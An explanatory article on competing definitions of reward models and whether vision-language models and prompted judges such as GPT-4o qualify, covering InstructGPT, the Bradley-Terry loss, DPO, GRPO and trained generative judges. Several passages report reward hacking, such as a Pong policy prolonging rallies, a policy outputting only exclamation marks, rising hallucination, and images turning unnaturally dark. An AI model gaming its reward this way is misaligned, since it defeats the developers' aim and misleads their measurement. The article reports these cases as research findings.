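# How reward models are defined, and whether the definitions cover vision-language models

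## What a reward model does and why its definition is disputed

A reward model is an AI model whose judgements of another model's outputs serve as feedback on those outputs. Developers mostly use reward models late in the training of chatbots and similar systems, to push a system that already writes fluent text towards the answers people prefer. Researchers agree on this much but disagree about what the term covers. Some reserve it for networks trained to output a score, while others apply it to anything that can provide this feedback, including an ordinary chatbot instructed to judge outputs. A third usage comes from benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Any system that a reward model benchmark can score tends to be listed in the results as a reward model.

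### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward, the model being trained is called the policy. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer. Something then judges the answer and returns a reward, usually one number. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded answers more probable and poorly rewarded ones less probable. Over many thousands of rounds, the policy drifts towards the kinds of answers that earn high rewards, so the quality of the judging limits how good its answers can become.

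For some tasks, the judge can be a simple program instead of a model. The program can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known solution, or run tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes these rule-based rewards from learned ones and recommends them wherever a task allows, since a program returns the same score every time and needs very little computation. For many tasks, such as giving helpful advice, no such program can check the result, and people are too slow and too expensive to read everything a policy writes during training, so a reward model scores the outputs in their place.

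The standard example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the models in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of a new set of prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which outputs they would prefer. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy, answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) updated the policy to raise the score. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and the largest policy had 175 billion,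 so a reward model can be much smaller than the model it helps train. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Selection, filtering and evaluation

A reward model's judgements can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N answers to one prompt and keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest, leaving the policy unchanged. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards, counts this among the training-free strategies and recommends them where fine-tuning is infeasible or too expensive. Best-of-N is also an inexpensive way to test how far answers can be optimized for a score before their quality falls. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to select summaries by either a reward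 model's score or ROUGE, an older metric that measures the overlap between a summary and a reference text. As they chose from more samples, the quality of the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a clearly lower level, than that of the summaries selected by the reward models.

A developer can also fine-tune a model on the winning answers, using selection to filter training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions, including one in which the reward model picks the preference pairs (a prompt with a better and a worse response) for a later round of training. One common form is called rejection sampling. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. It is therefore hard to say how much of the judging in such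 pipelines is done by purpose-built reward models and how much by general models with a prompt.

The last use of reward models is evaluation. Stiennon's team measured how often automatic metrics agreed with human labellers about which of two summaries was better. On summaries from the policy they had trained with human feedback, ROUGE's agreement rate fell to about 50%, which is chance, while the reward models' was 62%. Ouyang's team used reward model scores to choose between versions of their fine-tuned models. They also used them to choose an introductory prompt for the GPT-3 baseline, after two authors had each spent an hour writing candidates. Neither step trained a model, but both determined which system the team went on to use, so evaluation and feedback are less distinct than they may look.

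### Where the term comes from

Researchers had learned rewards from human ratings in experiments on simple tasks before they used the approach with deep neural networks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. A network learned to predict their choices, and a policy learned to maximise the predicted reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons in less than an hour. The paper usually calls the network a "reward predictor" and occasionally a "reward model". For the Atari games, the predictor took in four stacked image frames and output a single number, so the modern method has included rewards learned from images since it began.

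The same experiments produced an early case of what researchers now call reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward through flaws in the reward model instead of doing the task better. When the team fitted the predictor only to comparisons from the start of training, the policy for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring, so rallies went on indefinitely.

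Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the method into a research programme and gave it its name. A reward model learns from a user's feedback and then supplies rewards to an agent, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The proposal rests partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike's team worked with deep neural networks but noted that most of their approach did not inherently depend on them. Their account therefore specifies what a reward model learns from and what it is for, but leaves its architecture largely open.

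Reward models took their usual form later, when researchers applied the method to language. Stiennon's team took a language model that already wrote summaries and added a layer that outputs one number. They also released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. Light optimisation against an early reward model improved the summaries, but under heavier optimisation human approval fell short of what the model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. InstructGPT applied the same design to general instructions. Lambert still treats a language model with a small scoring layer as the default form of a reward model.

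### The Bradley-Terry loss

The contractors in these projects never gave the reward model a number to copy. They said only which answer was better. The usual way to get from choices to scores goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. As Lambert sets it out, every answer has a hidden score, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write r⁺ for the score of the chosen answer and r⁻ for that of the rejected one. Then

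P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r⁺ − r⁻)))

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred)

Training adjusts the network to make the loss small over all the pairs in the dataset. If the network gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, the probability of the human's choice is 1/1.22, or about 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70, and training would change the scores much more. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69.

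The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 would produce the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, and a reward of 2.0 means nothing on its own. Before reinforcement learning began, Ouyang's team shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, so they averaged the loss over all pairs from one ranking (six pairs for four outputs, 36 for nine).

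The formula doesn't depend on what kind of input the network takes. Christiano's team used the same kind of loss on game frames, with rewards summed over each clip. The formula does assume that the network outputs a number and that someone can train it, so a chatbot that answers an outside user's prompt in prose doesn't obviously fit.

### Models that take in images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text. Typically, one component turns the image into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the prompt's text. It can describe a photo, read a chart, or answer a question about either.

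An omni model both takes in and produces several media, such as text, images and sound. The "o" in GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, stands for "omni". An omni model functions as a VLM when it is given a picture and asked for a written reply.

GPT-4o is also a closed model, which means its developer keeps the weights (the numbers learned in training) private. Outsiders use the model through a product or an API, which lets their own programs send prompts and receive outputs. Anyone can download an open model's weights, run the model and train it further.

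### One photo and two answers

Is GPT-4o a reward model when it is prompted to pick the better of two answers? For example, a researcher might send it a photo of three mugs on a kitchen table, one lying on its side, along with the question of how many are upright and two possible answers. Answer A is that two are upright and the third has tipped over, and answer B is that all three are upright. The researcher instructs GPT-4o to compare the answers and end with the letter of the better one. GPT-4o writes a sentence or two and then the letter A, which a short script extracts. Lambert reprints a well-known text-only prompt of this sort, with instructions for the judge to explain its choice briefly, ignore the order and length of the answers, and end with a verdict in a fixed format. Adding a photo changes little.

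If a reward model is defined by how it was built and trained, GPT-4o prompted to act as a judge would naturally not count as one. It is a general assistant, the researcher has not fitted anything to preference data, and the output is prose rather than a score from a dedicated layer. Wu's survey, which by default uses "reward model" to mean a "model-based" one, describes these as dedicated models trained to evaluate outputs. But under the same heading it also includes general models prompted to act as judges, which would cover GPT-4o even though the description would exclude it.

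A functional definition identifies a reward model by the role its judgement plays. Wu also gives a definition of this kind, in which a reward model evaluates the quality of an output and produces a reward signal. Wu's broadest version even covers systems with no model in them, such as a rule that checks the answer against a known count of two mugs. Under a functional definition, whether GPT-4o counts as a reward model depends on how the letter A is used. If the script passes it to a training algorithm as a reward, GPT-4o has acted as the reward model. Zhong and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which off-the-shelf language models supplied the reward directly during reinforcement learning. If an application shows the user answer A and discards B, that is best-of-N with N equal to two. It is less clear whether GPT-4o qualifies if the letter only goes into a spreadsheet that compares two products,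 because Zhong and colleagues list data selection, policy training and inference as the uses of reward models, but not evaluation.

The benchmark-based definition is the easiest to meet. A typical reward model benchmark contains pairs of answers where the better one is already known, and a system gets a point each time it picks that one. GPT-4o can do this with the mugs, so it can appear in the results table next to networks that only score answers.

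The choice of definition affects what researchers can conclude from such a table. Lambert writes that generative reward models, which output their judgments as text, tend to score lower than other reward models on reward model evaluations. If a prompted general model counts as a reward model, that finding compares different designs of reward model. If it doesn't, the table compares reward models with a different kind of system, and a win for GPT-4o would suggest that developers might not need a reward model.

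The definition matters more when someone has to inspect a system. An auditor investigating what shaped a chatbot's behaviour would ask to see its reward models. Under the narrow definition, that request covers trained scorers and their preference data, but not a prompted GPT-4o, its prompt, the model version behind the API or the script that extracts its verdicts. A fault in any of these could train the policy badly, just as a badly trained scorer could. Public reports have the same gap, because a developer could train a model on millions of GPT-4o's verdicts and correctly state, under the narrow definition, that it had used no reward model.

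## Reward models defined as trained scorers

Under the construction-based definition, a reward model is a network that is trained on preference pairs and ends in a score head, a small layer that outputs a single number. The main argument for this definition is that people can check whether a network has a score head and whether its developer trained it on preferences. A definition based on whether a system supplies feedback is less stable, because that may change from one week to the next. The construction-based definition also fits common practice. Lambert notes that developers usually build the default design with a standard software class for text classification. The definition doesn't restrict the network's input, so a VLM can meet it as easily as a text-only model can.

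### Turning a vision-language model into a scorer

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a scorer built from an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. Suppose it has to score the answer that two of the three mugs in a photo are upright. The image encoder turns the photo into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model, or backbone, uses for words. The backbone then processes the photo, the question and the answer as one sequence. For each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers representing the sequence so far.

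In an ordinary VLM, a final layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to select the next token. Zang's team replaced this layer with a score head, which averages all the hidden states and outputs one number. Lambert's default design uses only the last token's hidden state.

The team trained the scorer on pairs of answers to the same image and question, using the Bradley-Terry loss to push the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. They froze the image encoder and projector and trained only the backbone and head. The original VLM had already learned to connect pictures with words, so the scorer needed only preference data.

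Most public preference pairs contained only text and very few involved video, so the team made new pairs for documents, mathematics and video. They used existing reference answers as the chosen answers and sampled alternatives from the original VLM. For mathematics, a program checked the alternatives against known solutions. For general questions and documents, GPT-4o compared each alternative with the reference answer, and the team used the ones it judged worse as the rejected answers. The scorer therefore learned partly from the judgments of a prompted GPT-4o, which is not itself a reward model under the construction-based definition. That definition requires training on preferences but does not specify whose.

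The team tested the scorer on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 problems where the task is to pick the better of two answers about an image. The scorer chose correctly 65.8% of the time, or 70.0% when the benchmark's three categories counted equally. The paper's claim to the best result relies on the second figure, since one closed model did slightly better on the first.

### The head and the training data

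Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested the parts of this recipe one at a time. With a single linear layer as the head, their scorer got 71.2% on VL-RewardBench. The score was 76.5% with two layers and a nonlinear function between them, but 71.4% with three layers, 69.1% with four and 73.5% with five. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the differences are noise. In a similar comparison, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, found a much smaller gap between the two-layer head (64.8% on average) and the linear one (64.0%).

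The choice of training data made more difference. In the BaseReward paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate scorer on each of 11 datasets. A text-only set of 63,000 pairs produced a VLM scorer that averaged 71.5% on multimodal benchmarks, while a multimodal set of 2 million pairs produced one that averaged 64.0%. They attribute the value of text data mainly to its safety and mathematics content. A scorer can apparently learn much of what it needs to judge answers about images from text alone. But adding multimodal pairs to the text data did not improve results on text-only benchmarks.

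The final BaseReward model added a two-layer head to Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter VLM, and was trained on 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, some multimodal and some text-only. It scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench and 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench. R1-Reward, a model trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, scored 82.2% on the latter. According to the paper's abstract, BaseReward had the best result on both benchmarks, but the main text ranks it second on Multimodal RewardBench and attributes this to a lack of coding data.

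### Scoring several answers in one pass

Both of these scorers process one answer at a time, so comparing four answers about a video means processing the video four times. Yang and colleagues avoided this by putting the video, the question and all the candidate answers into one sequence, with a special marker between answers. Their network, built on the 4-billion-parameter VLM Molmo2-4B, processes the sequence once. A two-layer head then converts the hidden state at the end of each answer into a score. If r₁ to r_N are the scores of N answers, the training loss is

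loss = −ln [exp(r_best) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_N))]

If the best answer scores 2.0 and the other three score 0.5, 0 and −1.0, the best answer gets a probability of about 0.71 and the loss is about 0.34. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. The team trained on about 436,000 examples, 35% of which had more than two answers.

When scoring four answers about a video, the one-pass scorer was up to 3.9 times as fast as a version that scored each answer separately. For images it was only about twice as fast, because the answers' text made up more of the input. The scorer averaged 71.2% over six benchmarks, the highest average among the open models compared, although some of the others scored higher on individual benchmarks.

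Each answer's hidden state can also draw on the answers before it. The team shuffled the answers during training to prevent a bias towards any position. In a comparison on a smaller dataset, the one-pass design averaged 64.8%, compared with 54.0% for separate scoring. The gap was smaller with a different VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B (65.1% against 63.0%), so the benefit depends heavily on the underlying model.

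### The scorers in reinforcement learning

All three teams also used their scorers to train a policy. Zang's team used PPO to train a chat model that started from the same VLM as the scorer. The chat model's score rose from 37.5 to 74.6 on WildVision, which uses questions from real users. Its scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading text in images changed by about three points at most.

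The WildVision result should be read with some caution because another AI model judges the answers. Zang and colleagues had removed training pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. When they left those pairs in, the policy's average answer grew from 274 to 361 tokens and its WildVision score rose further, to 76.2. They concluded that judge models tend to favour long answers, and they continued to exclude the pairs for the sake of users.

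The BaseReward paper trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. It compared three rewards: BaseReward's score, a rule that gave 1 for an exact match with the known answer and 0 otherwise, and a hybrid that gave 1 for an exact match and otherwise used BaseReward's score, mapped to the range from 0 to 1.

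| Reward used in training | WildVision (conversation) | MathVista (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Exact-match rule | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| R1-Reward | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| BaseReward with the rule | 54.0 | 64.3 |

BaseReward alone improved conversation but slightly reduced the mathematics score, while the hybrid improved both. In the paper's own figures, R1-Reward is slightly ahead of BaseReward on MathVista and on one general test, although the paper says that BaseReward beat it on every benchmark.

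Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B on 50,000 prompts, with four answers to each. With the one-pass scorer, the policy's WildVision win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. With a scorer that judged answers separately, the best of four attempts reached only 55.8%. Two of the other attempts ended in reward hacking: one policy responded to every input with a string of exclamation marks, and the other's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%.

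Yang's team attributes the difference to the one-pass scorer's direct comparison of answers. That may be right, but the runs also differed in other ways. None of the four separate-scoring runs used the one-pass run's learning rate or its penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best of them trained only a small set of added parameters, while the one-pass run updated the whole language model. The experiment therefore shows that a trained scorer can work well as a reward while a similar one fails badly, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

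### What the definition secures

A trained scorer returns a number without generating text, so it doesn't sample words at random and gives essentially the same score for the same input every time. Prompted judges are harder to keep stable, and Lambert notes that people often turn off random sampling to make the judges' ratings vary less. Zang and colleagues found that prompted VLMs often declared ties on VL-RewardBench's general questions, whereas a trained scorer rarely gives two responses the same score.

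Scoring also takes little compute. BaseReward needs eight scores to reward eight answers to one prompt. R1-Reward compares answers in pairs, and the BaseReward team ran it on all 56 ordered pairs, with written reasoning for each. Much of the training time was then spent waiting for rewards.

The definition also identifies a specific set of weights, which an auditor can store and test again later. Outsiders may still not get access to them, and Zang and colleagues complain that developers of proprietary reward models often leave the details unclear. The weights don't explain a score either. Zhang and colleagues call this type of model a "black box", and Yang's team lists the lack of written reasons among its scorer's limitations.

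The definition also separates the reward model from the policy. In Zang's experiment, the scorer and the chat model both started as copies of the same VLM. If the chat model behaves badly, researchers can test whether the scorer rewarded that behaviour.

Scores for different prompts don't necessarily share a single scale. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, and both answers in a pair share a prompt, so training never compares a score for the mug question with one for a question about a chart. Zang's team found that average scores differed between types of task. A high score therefore means an answer is good compared with other answers to the same prompt, and a user can't safely read it as an absolute grade.

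Where training happens to centre the scores matters for the BaseReward hybrid, because it combines them with a fixed reward of 1 for correct answers. A wrong answer with a raw score of 2.0 gets a reward of about 0.88 once the score is squeezed into the range 0 to 1. If training had happened to place every score 5 points higher, the same answer would get about 0.999, almost as much as a correct one. The team tested a penalty that keeps scores centred near zero, but dropped it because it reduced benchmark accuracy.

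The one-pass scorer is even further from using a single scale, because an answer's score can change with the answers before it. Its scores are comparable only within one group of answers. It still meets the definition, since it has a score head and its developers trained it on preferences, so a model can meet the definition without giving each answer a stable score.

### The reward implied by DPO

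Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a harder case. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a way to train a policy directly on preference pairs, without building a scorer first. They started from the usual aim of reinforcement learning with a reward model, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. For any reward, one policy achieves this aim best. Rearranging the formula for that policy gives the reward:

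r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. The number β sets how strongly the aim penalises drift from the reference model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too large to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Using the formula in the Bradley-Terry loss, with y⁺ for the chosen answer, y⁻ for the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), gives

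loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)])

Suppose training makes the correct answer about the mugs four times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the wrong answer half as probable. With β at 0.1, the correct answer's implied reward exceeds the wrong answer's by 0.1 × (ln 4 − ln 0.5), or about 0.21. Anyone with both models can calculate this difference, even though no network was trained to output it.

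Under the construction-based definition, a DPO-trained policy is not a reward model because it has no score head and no separate scorer. Zang and colleagues use the term more broadly and call such systems "implicit" reward models. On RM-Bench, a text-only benchmark, they report 63.8% for one of these systems and 68.8% for their own scorer.

The exclusion is less convincing if a developer freezes a DPO-trained model and uses its implied rewards to judge a different policy. Such a model has learned from preference pairs, returns a repeatable number and is separate from the policy it judges. Only the missing score head keeps it outside the definition, and the head is a very small part of the network to base a definition on. In Yang's scorer, it accounts for about 2.6 million of some 4 billion parameters.

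Requiring preference pairs causes a similar problem, because it would exclude two kinds of trained scorer that Lambert describes. Outcome reward models learn to predict whether a solution will turn out to be correct, and process reward models score each step of the reasoning. Developers usually train both on labels for individual solutions or steps, rather than on pairs of better and worse answers. It would be better to require training on labelled judgements of outputs.

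### Why prompted judges fall outside

A VLM that is only prompted to judge, like the prompted GPT-4o, does not meet the definition. Neither does a text-only chatbot with the same prompt, so the ability to handle images is irrelevant. Yang's paper tests Molmo2-4B both as a prompted judge, which does not meet the definition, and as the basis of the one-pass scorer, which does. The prompted judge averaged 59.7% on the six benchmarks, and the scorer averaged 71.2%.

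However, meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that a system is a better judge. The separate-scoring model that Yang's team trained from Molmo2-4B on the smaller dataset averaged 54.0%, worse than the untrained model with a prompt. For Qwen3-VL-4B, one-pass training raised the average only from 63.5% to 65.1%.

Some judge models are trained on preference data but have no score head. Zhang and colleagues tested one that writes "1" or "2" to indicate the better answer. It scored 53.1% on VL-RewardBench without training and 73.1% after training on preference data, close to the 75.6% of a score-head model trained on the same pairs. On that benchmark, training mattered much more than whether the model gave its verdict as a number or as text. The trained judge would fit a loose reading of the definition that required only training, but not a strict one.

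Lambert, Zang's team, Zhang's team and Yang's team all describe the scorer with a head as either the usual type of reward model or the type they build, but elsewhere they all count prompted models as a kind of reward model too. Their usage isn't always consistent. Lambert treats "LLM-as-a-judge" as another name for generative reward modelling, but also writes that many people began using such judges "instead of reward models". Zhang's team lists prompting a VLM as one of three approaches to reward modelling, but in its results tables it puts GPT-4o under "Proprietary Models" and lists only specially trained systems under "Reward Models".

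## Reward models defined by the feedback they supply

Under the functional definition, a reward model is anything that judges another model's outputs and supplies the judgements as feedback. The definition sets no conditions on architecture or training, so it can cover the prompted judges that the construction-based definition leaves out. In Wu's version, the reward signal reflects a desired property of the output, such as helpfulness, safety or correctness, and researchers may also call the reward model a verifier or evaluator.

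Defining reward models by the feedback they supply fits the structure of reinforcement learning. In a video game, the environment returns the reward as points. A conversation with a chatbot has no points, and Lambert describes the reward model as filling the environment's role by providing the learning signal.

Written as a function, the definition is

R(x, y₁, …, y_N) → a score for each answer, a ranking, or a critique

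Here x is the prompt, including any images, and y₁ to y_N are the answers. Judging is pointwise if the reward model scores one answer at a time and pairwise if it compares two.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a narrower definition in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. They define a reward model as a parameterised function that returns a number and can take extra context, such as a reference answer. They treat rule-based rewards as a separate mechanism because a fixed rule has no learned parameters. But they also say that the most common generative reward model is a language model prompted to act as a judge. Some of these judges are off-the-shelf models with no additional training, so the parameters don't have to come from training on judgements. Their formula for pairwise judging returns the better answer instead of a number, so even this survey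 uses more than one kind of output.

### Wu's taxonomy

Wu sorts reward models along four dimensions.

| What varies | Options |
|---|---|
| Base architecture | Model-based (scalar, generative or a mixture) or model-free |
| Reward format | A number, a written critique, or a reward implicit in the data |
| Scoring pattern | Pointwise or pairwise |
| Granularity | The whole answer or each step of the reasoning |

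InstructGPT's reward model is scalar and pointwise, and returns a number for the whole answer. GPT-4o with the mug prompt is generative and pairwise, and returns a short critique ending in a verdict. Wu's mixed, or "semi-scalar", models usually have two heads, one for a critique and one for a score.

The model-free category is harder to make sense of. It includes rules, which at least return a reward for each output, but also DPO. Wu writes that DPO avoids the need to train a reward model, yet the broad definition counts it as a type of reward model. Wu's default usage excludes the whole category to match earlier literature. The broad definition therefore describes where rewards come from better than it describes how researchers use the term.

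### From a written verdict to a reward

Reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO need a number for each answer, but a generative reward model writes text. The simplest way to get a number is to have the model end its text with a rating. If the rating is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, a script can extract the 3 and, if necessary, rescale it to 0.5 on a range from 0 to 1. The developer also has to decide what reward to give when the script can't find a rating. Since GRPO compares the rewards of answers to the same prompt, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if every answer gets the same rating, which often happens when ratings are coarse.

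A developer can get a finer scale from the judge's token probabilities. Wu describes GenRM, which asks a language model a question such as "Is the answer correct?" and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" a probability of 0.18. The reward is then 0.72, or 0.8 if the developer rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1. Another answer with a "Yes" probability of 0.65 would probably also get a written "Yes", but its reward would be lower. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call these models probability-based and separate them from critique-based ones, which write out their assessment. The method requires access to the token probabilities, which a closed model's API may not provide.

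Without the probabilities, a developer can run the judge several times with random sampling and count the verdicts. If six of eight runs choose answer A, A's reward could be 0.75, or 1 if the majority decides. Liu and colleagues mention a generative reward model that selects the better of two answers by majority vote. Voting reduces the effect of randomness in single runs, but it can't remove a bias that all the runs share, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

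Pairwise verdicts need one more step, because a win says nothing about how an answer compares with the rest of its group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, compared all the pairs in a group and used each output's win rate as its reward. For a group of G outputs,

win rate = wins / (G − 1)

advantage = (win rate − group's mean) / group's standard deviation

GRPO uses a number called the advantage to make an output more or less probable. If four answers are each compared once with the other three, and the best wins all its comparisons, the next wins two and so on, the mean win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.37.

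| Wins | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

*Pref-GRPO* addresses a kind of reward hacking in the training of image generators. Pointwise reward models often gave similar images almost the same score, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation of those scores turned trivial differences into large advantages. Images became unnaturally dark under one pointwise model, even as scores kept rising, and oversaturated under another. *Pref-GRPO* reports that using win rates instead of pointwise scores substantially reduced such problems and raised the overall result on its own benchmark by 5.84%.

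The arithmetic supports only part of their explanation. Pointwise scores of 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 produce the same four advantages as the win rates in the table, because the formula removes the scale. Win rates therefore don't stop GRPO from magnifying small differences in quality. If they help, it is probably because a judge ranks two similar images more reliably by comparing them than by scoring each alone, as the team also argues. Win rates also discard the size of a difference, so an answer slightly worse than the next one up gets the same advantage as one that is far worse. They also take a lot of computation, as the BaseReward team found when it ran R1-Reward on every pair.

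### How developers train generative reward models

Developers who want a better or cheaper judge than a prompted general model can train one to imitate critiques. Wu gives the example of Auto-J, which learned from judgements written by GPT-4. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of generated and edited images trained this way. Human experts refined the instructions for a teacher model, which wrote a checklist, or rubric, for each case. After the checklists were reviewed, the teacher used them to judge and score the images, and the experts calibrated the results. From about 48,000 such examples, the new judge learned to write its own checklist, answer each item with yes or no, and then give a score. Imitation teaches a judge how to structure an assessment, but it presumably also passes on any of the teacher's mistakes that the experts miss.

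Preference optimisation trains a judge on pairs of judgements instead of single examples. Both judgements in a pair concern the same answers, but one is better, for instance because it reaches the right verdict. The developer can train the judge on these pairs with DPO, as one would train a chatbot on pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues cite R-PRM, a judge of reasoning steps. Its developers took judgements from a stronger model and used them for imitation or DPO.

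The third method is reinforcement learning on verdicts that a program can check. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict on which of two answers is better. A simple rule then gives it a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the preference recorded in a dataset and 0 if it doesn't. During this training, the judge is the policy, and the rule supplies its feedback.

Preference pairs can also train a judge that scores answers one at a time. *IRPM* (2026) proposes this to avoid the computation needed to compare pairs while a policy trains. For each preference pair, the method samples several judgements of the chosen answer and several of the rejected one, then derives the judge's reward by comparing the two groups of scores.

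Bai and colleagues use a similar method and found that when they based the judge's reward on the Bradley-Terry formula, its scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. This happened because the formula always gives a higher reward for a wider gap between the scores, even if the judge already has the order right. They replaced the formula with a fixed margin, so widening the gap past that margin adds no reward. If the rejected image's average score is 5 and the margin is 1, a judgement that gives the better image 7 gets a reward of 1, and so does a judgement that gives it 9.

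### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

With only two possible verdicts, a judge can easily choose the right answer for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a public set of preference pairs in which people also wrote what was right or wrong with the answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better answer, its critique was flawed 26.1% of the time. The figure was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. In mathematics, the same models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning, because there are far more possible wrong answers.

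These figures depend on another model comparing each critique with the human one. The team labelled 49 critiques by hand to check this method, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 92% of their labels. The sample is small, and the method would also mark down a judge that raised a sound objection the human annotator hadn't thought of.

To discourage lucky verdicts, the team added a bonus for good reasons:

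reward = −1 if the output has the wrong format
reward = 0 if the verdict is wrong
reward = 1 + λ × c if the verdict is right

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. To compare the judge's critique with the human's, GPT-5 mini extracts the main points and calculates an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's points that match the human's) and recall (the share of the human's points that the judge covers). The value of c is 1 if the F1 score is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

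The team worked only with text, but the mugs can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the human makes only one point, that the third mug has tipped over. A judge that makes this point and one other has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is about 0.67 and it gets the bonus. If it makes two extra points, its F1 score falls to exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. For the others, the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM is a copy of the judge's base model with a score head, so a trained scorer helped train the generative judge. The team kept updating MetaRM during training because a frozen version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

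Wang and colleagues then compared the judges on seven text-only benchmarks:

| Judge | How it works | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General model with a prompt | 74.6% |
| New judge, 32 billion parameters | Generative, with the bonus | 73.0% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Scalar | 71.8% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | Scalar | 68.7% |
| New judge, 7 billion | Generative, with the bonus | 63.4% |
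| The same judge without the bonus | Generative, verdict only | 61.6% |
| Its base model, 7 billion | General model with a prompt | 52.1% |

The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the smaller judge, but the seven scores it lists for that judge average 63.4%. With the corrected average, the bonus adds 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The bonus helped on all seven benchmarks, but most of the improvement over the base model came from training on verdicts. Lambert's remark that generative reward models tend to trail existing ones held for the 7-billion-parameter judge, but the larger judge slightly outscored a scalar model more than twice its size, and GPT-5 did better than either with only a prompt.

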